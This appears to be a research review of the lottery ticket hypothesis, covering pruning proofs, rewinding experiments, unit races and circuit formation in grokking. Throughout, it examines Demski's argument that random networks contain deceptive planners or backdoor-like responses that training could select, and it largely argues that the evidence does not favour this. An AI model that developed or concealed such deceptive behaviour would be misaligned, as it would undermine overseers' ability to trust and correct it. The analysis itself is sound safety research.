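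*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) covers networks whose weights have limited precision, as they do on any real computer. The table gives the size, ignoring constant factors, of the random network that each proof requires to approximate a target network of width d and depth l with an error of at most ε.

| Proof | Type of network | Width | Depth |
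|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Fully connected | d⁵l²/ε² | 2l |
| Orseau and colleagues | Fully connected | d² log(dl) | 2l |
| Pensia and colleagues | Fully connected | d log(dl/ε) | 2l |
| Diffenderfer and Kailkhura | Two-valued weights | ld^(3/2)/ε + ld log(ld/ε) | 2l |
| Otsuka and colleagues | Attention with H heads | d log(Hd^(3/2)/ε) | No extra layers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights in steps of size s | d log(1/s) | 2l |

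### Choosing a mask is a form of training

These subnetworks are "untrained" only in that their weights keep their random values. Someone still has to choose the mask, and a mask over N weights can hold up to N bits. The mask that Ramanujan and colleagues found in Wide ResNet-50 keeps 30% of 69 million weights, and specifying a mask of that kind can take about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. SGD chose the mask by adjusting one score per weight using labelled photographs, just as ordinary training adjusts one value per weight.

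The proofs rely on the same capacity. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) states that pruning a network of m random weights can approximate any target network with up to roughly m/log₂(1/ε) weights. Specifying one weight to a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, so the m bits of the mask are about enough to specify the whole target. In effect, the mask encodes the target network, and the random weights determine which network each mask represents. Pensia and colleagues used this kind of counting to show that their bound is close to the best possible for shallow networks, since a random network with too few weights has too few possible masks to approximate every target.

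Zhou and colleagues reached a similar view by experiment, which they summarized as "masking is training". Frankle and Carbin's procedure sets the removed weights to zero. When Zhou and colleagues froze those weights at their starting values instead, the networks usually did worse, except at high levels of pruning. They suspected that training had already been moving most of the removed weights toward zero, and that setting them to zero completed the move. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it toward zero, and otherwise left it at its starting value. The resulting networks did as well as those from Frankle and Carbin's procedure under light pruning and better under heavy pruning.

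Comparisons between ways of choosing the mask support the same conclusion. Christopherson and colleagues tested several on FashionMNIST, a set of images of clothing in ten classes, always with the weights at their random starting values. The only masks that worked well came from long optimization on labelled images. Edge-popup reached 77.7% accuracy, and masks from repeated training and pruning, applied to the original random weights, reached 64.2%. Random masks that removed 90% of the weights gave 8.9%, which is about chance. SNIP and GraSP, which choose a mask before training, gave 9.5% and 11.3%, although their designers meant them to find subnetworks that train well, not ones that already work.

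Christopherson and colleagues' method improves on edge-popup, which requires the user to choose in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. They add dummy scores, not attached to any weight, that compete with the real scores for places in the mask, so the search itself determines the share. The method reached 82.7% accuracy while removing 81% of the weights, using about as much compute as ordinary training.

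Malach and colleagues showed that any method guaranteed to find the best mask efficiently in every case would also solve the general problem of training a small network, which complexity theorists have good reason to think is intractable. Edge-popup still works well in practice, as does ordinary training. But the difficulty of the search undermines the idea that training merely has to pick up a finished solution.

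### The proofs cover honest and deceptive networks alike

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random network contains a subnetwork that approximates each target network of a given size. So if a deceptive planner can fit into a network of width d and depth l, almost any random network that is twice as deep and somewhat wider contains a subnetwork that behaves like it.

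This supports Demski's argument by proving that large enough random networks contain a subnetwork capable of deception, provided that a smaller network could be deceptive. The pruning experiments could not prove this.

The same random network also contains an honest planner of the same size, a classifier that labels every cat a dog, and a subnetwork for any other function that a network of that size can compute. The ten routes in the example can be made to add up to 0.37, but they can also be made to add up to −0.37 (0.81 − 0.62 − 0.39 − 0.17), and nothing about the ten numbers favours either total. The existence of a deceptive subnetwork is therefore no better a reason to expect a deceptive model than the existence of an honest one is to expect an honest model.

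The theorems guarantee at least one mask for each target but don't compare how many masks different targets have, so the claim that deceptive planners have far more would need separate evidence. The proofs also start from the finished target and copy its weights. Kumar and colleagues describe the target as "merely a proof artifact" that nobody knows in practice. Applying the theorems to a deceptive planner therefore means assuming that the planner's weights are already given.

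### What the whole network computes

The ten routes also illustrate Flint's and Wentworth's point that a subnetwork's output may appear nowhere in the full network. The mask that produces 0.37x opens three routes and closes seven. Without the mask, all ten are open and the unit at the end receives −0.21x. That unit takes part in all 1,024 subsets of the routes but has only one output, and no other unit sums only the three chosen routes. Consistent with this, when Ramanujan and colleagues kept nearly all the weights of a random network, its outputs were random.

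Suppose gradient descent now trains the ten numbers to produce 0.37x, with everything else held fixed. The output depends only on their total, so a small increase in any of them has the same effect on the error. Gradient descent therefore raises each of the ten by 0.058, which takes the total from −0.21 to 0.37. The three routes that already gave the right answer are raised along with the rest, so they now add up to 0.544 and no longer give the right answer on their own.

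In a real network, the changes would differ from route to route because each change also depends on the weights further along. But gradient descent would still calculate them from the whole network's error, not from the error that a subset, deceptive or otherwise, would make on its own.

### Partial features as a starting point

The view that training selects circuits does not require a complete, working subnetwork at initialization if the full untrained network already computes rough features that training can build on.

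Malach and colleagues' second result lends this some support. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, pruned by removing whole units instead of single weights, so each remaining hidden unit computes what it did before. They proved that this kind of pruning is about as powerful as leaving the hidden units random and training only the weights that combine their outputs. That is enough for some tasks, so random units can be useful unchanged, and gradient descent can exploit them without a mask. Otsuka and colleagues mention related work in which randomly weighted transformers solved toy tasks. But imitating even a single well-chosen ReLU unit this way can require the number of random units, or the size of the weights, to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Subnetworks made by removing single weights avoid this limit because removing a weight changes what a unit responds to.

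Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) give more direct evidence in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. They trained very small networks to evaluate logical formulas made of clauses, where a clause is true if all four of its variables are true. After training, they could see how each hidden unit handled each clause. A unit that counts toward a "true" answer typically has positive connections to all four variables, while a unit that counts against it has one positive connection and three negative ones.

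Bebchuk and Shavit then looked at the same places in the untrained network. In networks with 32 hidden units, 59% of the places where one of these patterns eventually formed had started with at most one wrong sign, compared with 39% of all places. Patterns therefore tended to form in places that were already nearly right, but many such places never developed one, especially in units where several patterns competed for room.

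This is the best evidence for a head start, but it doesn't show that the final patterns were already present before training. About four in ten of them grew from places that were further off. In one run, masking all but a quarter of the first layer's starting weights also created patterns that the full random network did not have, and accuracy reached 0.856 before any retraining. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore warn against describing a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights".

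The patterns in this experiment were also only four signs long. Four random signs have a 5 in 16 chance of including at most one negative. For twenty signs the chance is about 1 in 50,000, and it roughly halves with every further sign. Rough versions of small features are therefore easy to find in a random network, but a rough version of something as complex as a deceptive planner would be extremely rare. Training might still assemble such a planner from many small features that were already partly formed. But most of those features, such as detectors for particular combinations of inputs, would be just as useful to an honest planner.

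## Whether training strengthens a subnetwork present at the start

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains well-initialized weights, but they did not test this. Later experiments have tested parts of the conjecture, mostly on image classifiers and toy problems with a known solution.

### Two kinds of ticket

Flint's review quotes a synopsis from Kokotajlo's *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020). Kokotajlo wrote that training reinforces a subnetwork that is already decent at the task and dampens the others. He called this his vague understanding of the hypothesis. A commenter pointed out that the original paper never measured how well a subnetwork performs before training. Kokotajlo replied by quoting three later papers on untrained subnetworks, including Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's multi-prize result. Daniel Filan, another participant,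 answered that none of the quoted passages claims that training reinforces these subnetworks.

Kokotajlo still thought it natural to infer that if one subnetwork does well before training and one does well afterwards, they are the same subnetwork, since that is the simplest explanation. He also had a seemingly strong argument. Researchers find the early ticket by taking the trained, pruned network and resetting its weights to their starting values, so both tickets use the same connections. For the tickets to be different, training would have to destroy the first and "build a new ticket on exactly the same spot".

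Filan replied that he thinks this is what happens. Many networks do well at any task, so without some special reason he would expect SGD to reach each good solution with roughly equal probability. The weights outside a ticket are also about as large as those inside it, so over a long training run they affect how the weights inside change.

Filan then noticed that the two of them had been combining separate experiments. Tickets found by rewinding a trained network are easy to train but don't perform well before training. The multi-prize tickets do perform well before training, but they come from a search over masks, not from rewinding. The argument about the same spot needs a single ticket with both properties. Kokotajlo replied that this "changes everything" about what he had been thinking, and added a note to his post saying that his account was importantly wrong, or at least went beyond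 the evidence. Filan said that he had read only the abstracts and skimmed the multi-prize paper.

He also said he would change his mind if someone trained a network, pruned it, returned the surviving weights to their starting values and found that this untrained subnetwork already performed as well as the multi-prize tickets do. He thought it would be too much of a coincidence for that subnetwork and the trained one to be totally different networks, but he would still want to check whether their weights were the same.

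That check is harder than it sounds because different weights can compute the same thing. For a ReLU unit, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, so multiplying all of the unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns a positive input x into 6x, as does a unit with weights of 6 and 1. Comparing these units weight by weight would suggest that they have little in common. A fair comparison has to put every unit on a common scale first, for example by rescaling its incoming weight vector to length one and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.

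Nobody in the discussion ran the test Filan wanted, but two experiments come close. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues' rewound ticket did much better than chance before any retraining but much worse than a trained network, so saying that it "doesn't perform well" is fair but incomplete. Bebchuk and Shavit's experiment with networks for logical formulas came closer. In the run where masking the starting weights gave an accuracy of 0.856, the fully trained network reached 0.978.

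The same run counts against reinforcement, though. Bebchuk and Shavit also applied the mask to the first-layer weights that the full network had at the end of training. Accuracy was 0.725, lower than with the same connections at their random starting values. If training worked by strengthening that subnetwork, the subnetwork should do better on its own afterwards. Instead, the trained network also relied on weights outside the mask. When Bebchuk and Shavit trained the masked network separately, it reached 0.963. This is a single run of a tiny network, so it can't settle much, but testing the conjecture requires this kind of before-and-after comparison.

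Their other runs partly test whether training builds the same thing in the same place. They took masks that kept half of the first layer's weights, chosen with the help of a trained network, and retrained from the original starting values. On average, 53% of the full network's clause patterns reappeared in the same hidden unit, compared with 20% for a random mask of the same size. The starting values and the mask together clearly preserve some of the full network's structure. But retraining often moved a clause's pattern to a different unit, usually when the original unit already had several patterns. Kokotajlo and Filan were therefore both partly right about where the patterns form.

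### Larger networks and rewinding

In larger networks, the pruning procedure usually finds no winning tickets at initialization. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) traces this to how much of the outcome of training is still undetermined at the start.

Frankle and colleagues took a network after k steps of training, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images, but with different random orderings and alterations. They then measured the error at points αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ on the straight line between the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, for α from 0 to 1. If the error stays flat along the line, the two networks lie in the same low-error region and are "linearly mode connected". If it rises, a region of higher error separates them. The team called a network stable at step k if the error rose by less than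 2 percentage points.

At initialization, only the small MNIST network was stable. For every other network, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable at some point during training, and their pruned subnetworks did so at the same time or earlier:

| Network | Images | Full network stable after | Pruned subnetwork stable after |
|---|---|---|---|
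| Small fully connected network | MNIST | 0% of training | 0% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

(VGG-16 and its subnetwork both became stable at around step 1,000, and the two percentages differ only by rounding.)

At these heavy levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. When its weights were rewound to initialization, the pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network. The same mask with fresh random weights reached 73.4%, and a random mask reached 73.1%, so neither the mask nor the starting values helped much. The subnetwork matched the full network when rewound to about the point where it became stable. Because the weights at that point are no longer random, Frankle and colleagues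 stopped calling such subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

For the larger networks, then, the region of solutions where training ends depends on the order of the images over the first few percent of training as well as on the starting weights. This doesn't prove that networks separated by a ridge of higher loss contain different circuits, since they may still compute nearly the same function. Selection could also happen after those early steps. But a subnetwork that works only with weights from step 1,000 is partly a product of the first 1,000 steps, so it can't support an argument that depends on what the random network contained before training.

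### Tickets relearn the solution they came from

Where rewinding does work, the ticket may succeed because of the training run that produced it. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with their "pruning solutions", the pruned networks with their trained weights still in place. They used a small MNIST network with 95% of its weights removed and a ResNet-50 with 80% removed, and rewound the ResNet-50 to an early point in training. As a control, they trained networks with the same masks from fresh random weights.

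The tickets started closer to the pruning solution than the controls. On MNIST the average distance was 13.6 for tickets and 17.5 for controls, and after training the tickets were more than three times closer. The ResNet-50 tickets ended at a distance of 39, compared with 216 for the controls. Error also stayed low along the straight line from a trained ticket to the pruning solution, but rose partway along the line from a trained control.

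The retrained ResNet-50 tickets also made predictions similar to those of the pruning solution, disagreeing with it on 9.4% of images, compared with 20.3% for the controls. Pruned networks from separate training runs disagreed on 16.2%. A ticket therefore resembles the network it came from more closely than one well-trained network normally resembles another. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the pruning solution.

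A trained weight equals its starting value plus whatever training added, so the original starting values tend to lie closer to the trained ones than fresh random values do. The mask also records which weights training made large. Resetting the weights and training again therefore starts near a point from which the first run already reached low loss, which makes the success of retraining less surprising.

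If training strengthens a subnetwork present at the start, a ticket should relearn the full network's solution, because that solution developed from the ticket. But this result is just as likely if the full network built its solution with all its weights and the mask preserves the outcome. Finding more tickets that train well therefore can't decide between the two explanations.

Wang et al. (2026), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that a large network can be shrunk drastically while its learning follows the same course. Even so, the large network might not learn by selecting a small part of itself.

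### A winning ticket inside a larger network

A direct test has to leave the subnetwork attached to the rest of the network. Flavio Martinelli, Johanni Brea and Wulfram Gerstner ran such tests for *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. They object to the common story that a large network succeeds because it contains more tickets, and collected about forty quotations that express or encourage it from research papers, lecture slides and blogs. They include Kokotajlo's summary, with a note that he later doubted it.

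Taken literally, the story assumes that a large network will succeed if it contains one winning subnetwork, and that whether each subnetwork succeeds doesn't depend on the others. Training a large network would then amount to training many small ones side by side and keeping the one that works.

To test the first assumption, Martinelli and colleagues built a "teacher" network with two inputs and four hidden units, and trained "student" networks of the same size to reproduce its output. A perfect solution exists, since a student with the teacher's weights would have zero error. Of 100 random starts, 7 reached an error of practically zero. Those seven sets of starting weights are winning tickets in the simplest sense, because each is known to succeed when trained on its own.

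They then added one, two or three hidden units with random weights to each ticket, using 30 random draws for each ticket and number of added units, and trained the enlarged networks. With one added unit, only about 65% of runs succeeded. If containing a winning ticket were enough for training to succeed, every run would have succeeded.

The error depends on the summed output of all five units, so the fifth unit changes the error, and therefore the gradient for the other four, from the first step. For the ticket to win as described, the original four units have to reach their solution and the fifth has to fade until it contributes nothing. Martinelli and colleagues think this explains how the hypothesis can hold while the conjecture fails. Pruning removes the weights that ended up near zero, so it covers only cases where the rest of the network did fade away.

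A success rate of 65% is still far higher than the 7% for four-unit networks trained from random starts. A good start doesn't guarantee success, but it helps, and Demski's argument requires only a good chance that a particular ticket wins. But the successful runs don't show that the ticket won, because five units can reproduce the teacher in many ways, and a run counts as a success whichever units reproduce it.

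The other test used a more realistic network, a six-layer image classifier from Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 experiments. Martinelli and colleagues found winning tickets by repeated pruning and then restored half of the deleted connections, chosen at random. Before ordinary training began, they ran an optimizer for 5,000 steps to make the starting values of the restored weights as harmful as possible. The optimizer minimized the cosine similarity between two gradients on the ticket's weights, one computed with the ticket alone and the other with the restored connections in place. At the minimum of −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

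Restoring the connections directly affected only the ticket's first step, but it lowered accuracy at nearly every level of pruning. Only the most heavily pruned tickets did better with them, probably because they had so few weights left that any addition helped.

When the restored connections had ordinary random values, the tickets did as well as they had alone, and often slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But real networks start from random weights, which nobody chooses to sabotage a ticket. For image classifiers, the experiment shows that the connections around a ticket can ruin its performance, but that they don't when their values are typical. As with the five-unit students, the enlarged network's good accuracy doesn't show which of its parts produced it.

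### How fast failure falls with width

The assumption that tickets are independent leads to a numerical prediction. Suppose a network with four hidden units fails with probability p₀. A network with m units contains "m choose 4" different groups of four. If the large network fails only when every group fails, and the groups fail independently, then

P(failure) ≤ p₀^(m choose 4).

Suppose p₀ is one half. Five units contain 5 groups of four, so the predicted failure rate is 2^−5, or about 3%. Six units contain 15 groups, and the rate falls to one in 33,000. Eight units contain 70 groups, and the rate is 2^−70, less than one in a billion billion. Doubling the width from four units to eight would therefore raise the chance of success from one half to almost one. The prediction is even more extreme if a ticket is a set of connections rather than units. With two inputs and one output, eight units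 have 24 connections, and there are about 2.7 million ways to keep twelve of them.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 student networks at each width from four to seven units. Failures became rarer as the networks grew, but far more slowly than either way of counting predicts. Groups of four units overlap heavily, so they can't be independent. In an eight-unit network, each unit belongs to 35 of the 70 groups and has the same weights in all of them. Even groups that share no units affect one another, because they are trained on the same error.

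They also tried more modest ways of counting. One counts only groups that have no units in common, so eight units hold two tickets. Another treats each unit as a ticket for one part of the task and counts the network as successful if enough of its units succeed. The measured failure rates lay between the predictions from these two methods.

Frankle and Carbin's XOR networks allow a similar comparison. They failed in 82.4% of runs with two hidden units, the minimum, and in 7.1% with ten. The different ways of counting give the following predictions for ten units:

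| What counts as an independent ticket | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every pair of units (45 pairs) | 0.82⁴⁵, about 0.02% |
| Each single unit, with two successes needed | about 4% |
| Pairs with no unit in common (5 pairs) | 0.82⁵, about 38% |

The measured 7.1% is hundreds of times higher than the first prediction and again falls between the other two. The lottery comparison therefore works better if single units are the tickets.

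This also matters for the worry that bigger networks hold more deceptive tickets. The number of tickets grows exponentially with network size if every possible mask counts as one, but the number of real chances for a given outcome need not grow nearly as fast, and in these experiments it didn't.

### More directions instead of more tickets

Martinelli and colleagues offer another explanation of why wide networks train well, which they call escape dimensions theory. It concerns the loss landscape, a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the network's error. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. In a narrow network it often ends in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the error although much better settings exist elsewhere.

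Suppose a network with one hidden layer is stuck at a local minimum. If one hidden unit is replaced with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and the original outgoing weight a is split between them as γa and (1 − γ)a, the output doesn't change and the gradient is still zero. Fukumizu and Amari proved this in 2000.

But the copies can now move apart. Take a unit with a single input x, an incoming weight w and a smooth response σ. Raise the incoming weight of one copy by δ and lower that of the other by γδ/(1 − γ). To first order the two changes cancel. What is left is a change in the output of about

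½ · a · γ/(1 − γ) · δ² · x² · σ″(wx),

where σ″ measures how sharply the response bends. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is positive when γ lies between 0 and 1 and negative otherwise. Changing the split can therefore reverse the effect on the error, and unless that effect averages out to exactly zero over the data, some splits let the error fall. The old hollow has become a saddle, which is like a mountain pass: the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. Every added unit contributes more such exits.

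Some parts of the new region are still flat or even trap gradient descent, and a network that escapes may not reach the lowest error. Martinelli and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a three-unit student of a four-unit teacher got stuck at an error of about 0.0001. When they split one of its units at the start of training, the wider network followed almost the same path and slowed down at about the same error, but then reached the teacher's weights as the two copies separated. In the second, a stuck four-unit student escaped when widened to five units, but only into another local minimum with a lower error.

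On this account, the local minima of narrower networks appear in a wide network as saddles, which training can escape, and the narrower networks are not present as separate competing subnetworks. If one hidden layer is more than about 1.5 times as wide as the task requires, families of perfect solutions outnumber these saddles. Martinelli and colleagues caution that such counts don't give the probability of reaching either.

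If Martinelli and colleagues are right, the success of large networks is not evidence that training selects ready-made subnetworks, because the extra directions, or escape dimensions, explain that success without them. This doesn't rule selection out, though. Escape dimensions explain how training reaches a low error, but Martinelli and colleagues set aside the question of how the solutions behave on new data. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an honest model rather than a deceptive one with the same training error.

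### A race between units

The best support for some kind of selection comes from studies of single units. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) illustrates the role of luck with a simple task resembling XOR. The data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and a network needs at least one hidden unit pointing into each quadrant. Four units are enough if they start in different quadrants. If every quadrant is equally likely for every unit, four units cover all of them about 9% of the time (4!/4⁴), and ten units do so about 78% of the time. The larger network is more likely to start with a unit in every quadrant, but no group of its units solves the task before training.

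*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analyzes training in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that sorts inputs into two classes. Each unit responds to only some inputs and in effect learns only from those. A unit's incoming weights form a vector in input space. Early in training, gradient descent turns this vector toward a target direction, roughly the sum of the inputs the unit responds to from one class minus the sum of those from the other. Units that respond to similar inputs have similar targets.

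A unit whose arrow is far from its target mostly turns and hardly grows. As it comes closer, it starts to grow. Let a be the length of a unit's incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, so that a measures the unit's influence on the output. Let δ now be the angle between the arrow and its target, λ the learning rate, and G the strength of the pull toward the target. Before the error has fallen much,

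da/dt = λ · G · cos(δ) · a,

and if G and δ stay roughly constant, a grows in proportion to e^(λG·cos(δ)·t).

Because the growth is exponential, a small lead becomes a large one. For example, a unit 26 degrees from the target has a cosine of about 0.9, and a unit 53 degrees away has a cosine of about 0.6. By the time λGt reaches 10, the first has grown by a factor of e⁹ and the second by e⁶. If they started equal, the first now has about twenty times as much influence.

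The larger units then reduce the error, which weakens the gradient for every other unit with the same target. The slower units stop growing before they have much effect on the output, and an engineer can later prune them. Pinson describes this as winners depriving losers of the updates they would need to catch up. This form of selection depends on the interaction between units, which the lottery story leaves out.

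Pinson trained networks with 250 hidden units on grey CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With 200 images and very small starting weights, a unit's angle at initialization largely predicted whether it would end up among the most influential, and its angle after 500 steps, before the error dropped, predicted this very well. By then, many units had turned to nearly the same direction. Merging those that matched almost exactly left 150 units and raised the error by only 0.1%.

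The effect was weaker in more ordinary conditions. With starting weights of a conventional size, the early angle still correlated with final influence, but the exponential growth was less clear and merging units damaged the network. With 2,000 images, the growth pattern was even fainter. Pinson expects this because a harder task has more target directions, so with the same number of units, fewer compete for each direction.

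The mathematics is also limited because it assumes that each unit responds to the same set of inputs throughout the period in question. This is plausible for groups of similar units before the error drops, but less so afterwards. Once the error falls, the targets can move, and a unit that started badly may be well placed for the new targets. Some groups of units also learn much later than others. For these reasons, Pinson doesn't think anyone can fully predict the winners from the starting weights. The theory covers only a single hidden layer and two classes, and still has to be extended to the deep networks in current use.

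*Feature Purification* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion by proof. In its model, a unit that starts well enough aligned with one feature of the data grows toward that feature faster than toward any other. If the network has slightly more units than there are features, every feature has at least one such unit, and only a few units could compete for it. In the proof, the winning unit also moves away from its random starting weights and becomes a cleaner detector, so training changes the unit as well as strengthening it.

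Martinelli and colleagues discuss Pinson's paper without dismissing it, but they point out that it relies on special conditions (fixed responses and vanishingly small starting weights) and changes the meaning of "ticket" from a subnetwork to a unit. They don't claim that the properties of a lottery never hold, and one of the two ways of counting that came closest to their own data treats units as the tickets. The results are consistent with each other if training selects among units but not among whole subnetworks. In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks, crowded units lost patterns that were nearly right, which fits this explanation because the patterns had to work together.

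At least in shallow networks, training seems to favour units whose random initial weights happen to point in a useful direction. These units do not reliably perform any part of the final computation until training has changed the direction of their weights and made them larger.

### Accidental responses in winning units

Pinson's mechanism can also be used to follow a hidden response through training. Suppose the earlier classifier of cats and dogs has one extra input, s, which equals 1 if the photograph has a yellow square and 0 otherwise. No photograph in T has a yellow square, so s is 0 throughout T. A hidden unit starts with a random weight u on s and an outgoing weight v. The gradient for u is proportional to s, so training on T leaves u unchanged.

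Suppose the unit outgrows the others because its other weights point in a useful direction. Its outgoing weight v then grows, which also amplifies its accidental response to the square, because that response reaches the output with strength u × v. If v and the useful incoming weights each grow twentyfold, the accidental response at the output also grows twentyfold, while the useful response grows 400-fold.

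Training on T therefore doesn't remove the accident, as Demski's fourth premise holds, but it doesn't favour it either. Some winning units will happen to push the answer toward "cat" when a square appears and others toward "dog", so their effects partly cancel. The finished classifier may react slightly and arbitrarily to yellow squares. For a dependable backdoor, u would have to grow in a coordinated direction across many units, which requires training photographs that contain yellow squares.

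A deceptive planner would be active on every training example and would need many units in several layers to work together. In Pinson's race, a unit gains its lead by reducing the error while most other units still have little influence, so parts of a planner that help only in combination would not gain a lead. A network with one hidden layer is too simple to show whether whole circuits race in this way. Researchers have looked for races between circuits in other networks, including small transformers that learn modular addition.

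## What is seen when circuits form during training

The safety argument is about circuits, which have to work inside the intact network. Since 2022, researchers have understood a few small circuits in enough detail to follow them through training.

### A circuit whose parts are useless alone

It is puzzling that gradient descent forms circuits with several parts, because one part may not lower the error until the others exist. The same problem arises for search algorithms. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Neel Nanda (2022) suggested that lottery tickets mostly explain how such circuits form.

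His main example was the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers contain heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, which the model reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. The circuit predicts "urs" in two steps:

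1. A previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The position of "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" searches for a position that "D" came before. It finds "urs" and copies it to the output.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out that the circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They feed the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and measure how strongly each head attends from a token in the copy to the token that came after it the first time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit further, into five computations that form three interacting subcircuits.

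Nanda trained a small transformer on random tokens with one repeated stretch. Neighbouring tokens are unrelated, so a previous-token head can't lower the error by itself, and an induction head needs that head's output to find a match. The network still learned the task, and did so abruptly. Nanda did not check that it had formed exactly this two-head circuit, but a single head could not have solved the task.

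A speculative appendix to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives three possible explanations for how circuits form. The weights might change at random until they happen to form part of a circuit. One part of a circuit might develop first because it is useful for something else, as a light-sensitive membrane is useful before there is a lens. Or the randomly initialized network might already contain rough versions of many circuits, and SGD would reinforce the useful ones and suppress the rest.

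They favoured the last explanation. Some heads may start out attending about equally to all earlier tokens. Such a head copies a little of "D" to the position of "urs", mixed with the other earlier tokens. A rough induction head can make slight use of that, so the loss then falls further if the first head concentrates on the previous token.

A simple model shows why the result would look sudden. Let u and v be the strengths of the two parts, and let the circuit's effect be u × v. While the error is still high, each part grows at a rate proportional to the other:

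du/dt = v and dv/dt = u.

If both parts of a circuit start at 0.01, each grows as 0.01·eᵗ, and the circuit's effect, which is their product, grows as 0.0001·e²ᵗ. The effect reaches 1 after 4.6 units of time but is only 0.01 halfway through. Nanda calls such a jump in ability a phase change. If both parts start at exactly zero, neither grows.

On this account, training builds most of the circuit, and the untrained network contains only a vague version of one component. If diffuse attention is common among untrained heads, even that vague version hardly requires a lucky initialization.

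*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* argues that the lottery ticket explanation of phase changes, like that of double descent, requires the conjecture. It adds that phase changes are not evidence for the conjecture, because other explanations are available. Nanda and colleagues suspected that all three explanations contribute. Replying to a comment on his original post, Nanda agreed that the evidence was fairly weak, because a ticket present at initialization is hard to distinguish from one that training happens to produce in the first 200 steps. That difference matters for Demski's argument, which is about the network before the first step.

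### Grokking and modular addition

Nanda's post was mainly about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, learns to handle new ones. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 positions, 100 + 20 = 7.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but needed around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

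They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It combines the angles for a and b, and scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. With one frequency, the best wrong answer always scores 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five of the 56 possible frequencies, and no wrong answer does that well on all five.

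Once they knew the five frequencies, they could measure the circuit's progress at earlier points in training. "Restricted loss" is the error when only those frequencies contribute to the output. "Excluded loss" is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies. |
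| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Removing the frequencies did more and more damage, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorized solution, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. |

The circuit therefore grew gradually, long before the sudden improvement, so the network is unlikely to have found it by a random walk. But the circuit had no detectable effect at the start, and the network fitted the training pairs without it. Without weight decay or another form of regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions), the network did not grok.

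Nanda's favourite evidence that something was there from the start came from Eric Michaud. The trained network's embedding, the list of values that represents each number, forms a circle along two directions. Michaud looked at the untrained embedding along the same directions and found that it was already roughly circular. But Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that a random embedding with at least as many dimensions as there are numbers contains a perfect circle for every frequency, if you can choose the directions freely. Nanda's embedding had 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, so a circle in the untrained network doesn't show that its frequency had any advantage over the others.

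### Which frequencies survive

Ding and colleagues tested whether some frequencies have an advantage. They measured how strong each one was in the random embedding, then trained a small network without attention layers on modular addition. All the frequencies started at similar strengths, and three to five usually survived.

Researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training data. A frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived nearly every time, but it rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

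Initial strength did not fully determine which frequencies survived, though. In another test, the researchers made two frequencies strong and reduced all the others to almost nothing. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-absent ones. A classifier that used both initial strength and early growth separated the frequencies that survived from those that died out with 83.8% accuracy. That could be less impressive than it sounds, because if four of 29 frequencies survive, as could happen with the 59 numbers used in one of their experiments, predicting that every frequency dies out is right 86% of the time. The correlation and the direct manipulation are better evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

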